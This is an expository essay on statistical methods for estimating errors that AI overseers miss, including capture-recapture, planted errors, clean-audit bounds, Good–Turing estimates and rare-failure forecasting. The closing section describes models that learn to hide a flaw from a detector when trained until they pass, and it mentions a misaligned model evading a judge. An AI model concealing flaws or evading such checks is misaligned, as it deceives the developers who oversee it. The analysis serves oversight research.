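| | Visible errors | Hidden errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Found by each overseer | 225 | 15 | 240 |
| Found by both | 202.5 | 1.5 | 204 |
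| Found by at least one | 247.5 | 28.5 | 276 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | 250 | 150 | 282 |

A developer who pooled all the errors would conclude that six remained, when 124 did. Nearly all the errors that more than one overseer found are visible ones, which makes the overseers look more thorough than they are. Separate estimates for visible and hidden errors would be correct on average, but the estimate for hidden errors would depend on one or two errors found in common.

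*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies the method to two automatic classifiers, one based on keywords and one on meaning, run on a sample of 2,000 betting markets. One flagged 49 markets and the other 56, with 30 flagged by both. A version of the formula adjusted for small samples gives an estimated total of 91, with a 95% interval from 78 to 104. The paper treats this as a diagnostic rather than a population total, because the estimate is too low when classifiers tend to flag the same markets. Estimates based on AI judges would also be too low, since their errors are correlated too.

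### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to decide whether a document needs another inspection. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested six estimators on eight requirements documents. Each document contained between 15 and 29 known defects and was inspected by six to eight software professionals at NASA. The researchers then pooled the inspectors' results to form teams of different sizes and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

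The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers. With three inspectors, the estimator that offered the best compromise was typically 27% too low, and another once gave an estimate 15 times the true number.

Briand and colleagues recommended a "jackknife" estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of errors found by at least one of k reviewers and adds (k − 1)/k times the number found by exactly one. In the example above, 72 errors were found only once, so the estimate is 276 + 72/2 = 312. This is better than 282 but still well short of 400.

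Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimated the number of remaining faults, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. They tried grouping faults by how many reviewers had found them. According to Briand and colleagues, one way of grouping improved the estimate but left it too low, and another made it too high. A later review, *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, concluded that most evaluations favoured the jackknife estimator but that engineers still needed to report experience from practice.

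These tests may overstate the method's accuracy. Briand and colleagues could measure accuracy only against defects that somebody had already found. Any defect that everyone missed would make the true total higher and the underestimates worse.

### Bugs that AI agents and maintainers find

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers search independently. They took 20 code repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had AI agents search the old code. The best agent found only 20.8% of these bugs. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the agents' findings that matched no fix as real.

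Within the same type of bug, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with one another a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. A capture-recapture estimate from two runs of one agent would therefore be much too low. An estimate from an agent and the maintainers could be too high, because searchers who look for different things find few of the same bugs even when each is thorough.

Paina and colleagues also estimated the total from how quickly maintainers were fixing old bugs. Extending that trend suggests that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 5,900 of the bugs within five years and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. But this estimate covers only bugs that people eventually notice and choose to fix. The researchers calculate that more than two thirds of the valid bugs reported by agents would still be unfixed after a decade.

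### Planted errors

Error seeding measures the detection rate directly. A developer plants S errors, and a reviewer who doesn't know where they are catches s of them, along with n natural errors. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the number of natural errors is

N ≈ nS / s.

If the reviewer catches 60 natural errors and 15 of 20 planted ones, the estimated detection rate is 75%, which implies a total of 80 natural errors, 20 of them uncaught. This estimate is imprecise because only 20 errors were planted. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 51% to 91%, which corresponds to a total of 66 to 118 natural errors.

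Planting more errors would narrow the interval but would not correct for a difference in difficulty between planted and natural errors. If the reviewer catches natural errors only half as often as planted ones, the detection rate for natural errors is 37.5%, so there are 160 of them and 100 remain uncaught. Briand and colleagues trace the method to a 1972 proposal by Mills, and cite a later objection by Musa and colleagues that planted defects are much easier to find. CriticGPT also did relatively better on inserted bugs, though its training may explain this.

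Developers can make the test more realistic by planting real errors that earlier reviewers missed and somebody later discovered. One example is the overflow bug in binary search, which nobody would have thought to plant while it went unnoticed in textbooks.

### Audits that find nothing

Suppose an auditor examines n randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is q, the chance that all n outputs are correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate for which this chance is at least 5% is

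q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. After 300 clean audits, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this rule (citing Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) to work out when people can safely stop checking an AI's drafts. In one example, checking is worthwhile unless fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain a defect. Showing that the rate is this low takes 352 audits with no failures.

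The rule assumes that the auditor would notice any error. If the auditor catches only a share d of errors, each audit reveals one with probability qd, so the limit applies to qd instead of q. The limit on the error rate becomes

q ≤ 3 / (nd), approximately.

If an auditor catches a fifth of errors, 300 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 5%. If the auditor catches a tenth, the limit is 10%. If the auditor catches none, no number of clean audits can set a limit.

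Developers could estimate d, the share of errors an auditor catches, by planting errors, but the estimate will be wrong if planted errors are easier or harder to catch than natural ones. If an auditor catches 75% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, 300 audits that find no errors will appear to put an upper limit of 1.3% on the error rate, when the correct limit is 5%.

The detection rate also depends on how long the auditor looks. Lijo assumes that an auditor who spends V minutes finds an error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. If κ is five minutes, a five-minute audit catches 63% of errors and a one-minute audit catches 18%. The limits after 300 clean audits are then about 1.6% and 5.5%. This model assumes that enough time will reveal any error, so it excludes blind spots.

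A run of clean audits may reduce d by making the auditor less careful. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When told the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used only one model, but human reviewers also tend to miss more errors when they expect few.

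### Kinds of failure that have not yet appeared

A developer may be able to fix any failure once it appears and want to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953, uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, f₁, in n tests:

P(next test reveals a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n.

If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 1.2%, because any of those 12 sessions would have revealed a new kind if it had come last. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tested this estimate on simulated bugs, including a set of 20 equally common ones, where it was on average equal to the true chance or slightly above it.

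A single estimate can still be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the margin of error that holds however the kinds of error are distributed. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 samples and half a point for a million. So if 1,000 sessions give an estimate of 1.2%, the true figure could be as high as about 17%, unless a sharper method can narrow the margin.

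A related formula, Chao's lower bound, estimates how many kinds of error remain unseen rather than how often they occur. If f₁ kinds have appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, there are probably at least f₁² / (2f₂) unseen kinds. With 12 kinds seen once and six seen twice, the estimate is at least 12 unseen kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on this literature to measure how often a deployed system will meet situations for which it has too little data.

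Developers also tend to check their results repeatedly and stop testing when the numbers look good. This makes an ordinary 95% limit unreliable, because every check is another chance to stop during a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derived limits that hold at every point in testing simultaneously, so a developer can stop at any time. On records of real sessions with coding agents, their limits were tighter than a Good–Turing limit adjusted for repeated checks, and even tighter than a Good–Turing limit valid for only a single check.

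The basic method requires a function that correctly decides whether each output contains a failure. Li and colleagues extend it to use an AI judge for some of this work, but they still need ground-truth labels for some outputs. If experts supply those labels and all of them overlook a kind of failure, the method never counts it as new. The limit can then approach zero as testing continues, even though that failure keeps occurring.

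### Forecasting rare failures

Testing each prompt a few times gives little information about rare failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) calls a prompt a "hidden failure" if it produces no failures in five responses but does produce them in deeper testing. Five good responses are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, by the formula for clean audits.

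In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely word at every step, 1.6% of requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each, 74% produced at least one. Some of these may be false alarms, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests by mistake. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably do not explain most of the increase.

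Sampling thousands of answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling instead. They altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, that model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.2 / 1,000, or 0.02%. The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

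*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how rare a failure has become after safety training. The method reverses the changes that training made to the model's word probabilities and continues in that direction until the failure is common enough to measure. It then extrapolates back to the trained model, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling, for rates as low as a few failures per 100,000 answers.

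The method can miss failures that take a different form in the altered model. On one coding task, none of the failing programs from direct sampling appeared among those from the altered model, and importance sampling produced an estimate about 1% of the true rate. The straight-line estimate was much closer on that task, but on another it was only 12% of the true rate. The researchers warn that their confidence intervals cannot account for forms of failure absent from the sample.

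These methods estimate failure rates for particular prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives many more of them than the developer tested. They measure the probability p that each prompt produces a certain behaviour and use a pattern from extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. For the riskiest of n prompts, the pattern is

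ln(−ln p) ≈ A − k ln n,

where A and k come from fitting a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in 10⁵ answers, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 0.8, and the formula predicts that it will do so again with each tenfold increase. For 100,000 prompts it would be 4 × 0.8², or 2.56, which means about one answer in 360.

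Jones and colleagues used this to forecast whether Claude models would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes they tried, forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

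For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of a specific answer or keyword, so they did not need a judge. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and did not study what happens when users start asking different things. Even small changes in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues found one request where an ordinary rephrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

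All these forecasts start from a failure somebody has already defined. They can show that this failure is more common than ordinary testing suggests, but they can't reveal other failures that nobody has thought to measure. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that evade the judge, which would make the estimated rate too low.

### Checks kept out of training

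A developer can also use a detector to estimate whether a whole model has a hidden flaw. Suppose a share π of candidate models have the flaw, and the detector flags a share d of these and a share f of sound models. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passes has the flaw is

P(flaw | pass) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

If half of 100 candidate models have the flaw and the detector flags 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, 10 flawed and 45 sound models will pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 50% to 18%.

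This calculation assumes that the developer discards the models that fail. If the developer instead trains them until they pass, training might remove the flaw from 20 of the 40 flawed models that the detector flagged and teach the other 20 to hide it. All 100 models would then pass, but 30 would still have the flaw, including the 10 that the detector missed at first. That is fewer than the 50 that had the flaw before training, but a pass would no longer help to identify the sound models. Kutasov and colleagues considered it risky to train Claude on scenarios like their tests for much the same reason.

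A detector kept out of training stays useful only if the developer also avoids training against it indirectly. A developer who changes the training method after each failure, and keeps whatever change produces a pass, may select for models that hide the flaw. If this lowers the detection rate from 80% to 40%, the chance that a passing model has the flaw rises from 18% to 40%. At a detection rate of 20%, that chance is 47%, so a pass is hardly any evidence that the model lacks the flaw.

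Retraining can make a pass weaker evidence that a model is sound, even if the detection rate stays the same. Suppose a detector fails 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, and each new candidate has an independent 50% chance of being flawed. The first to pass then has an 18% chance of a flaw, however many failed before it. But candidates trained in nearly the same way are likely to share a flaw. If two candidates either both have it or both lack it, and the detector's mistakes are independent, the probability of a failure followed by a pass is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 with the flaw and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 without it. The passing model then has a 64% chance of having the flaw, up from 50% before either test, but a developer who reported only the pass would put it at 18%.
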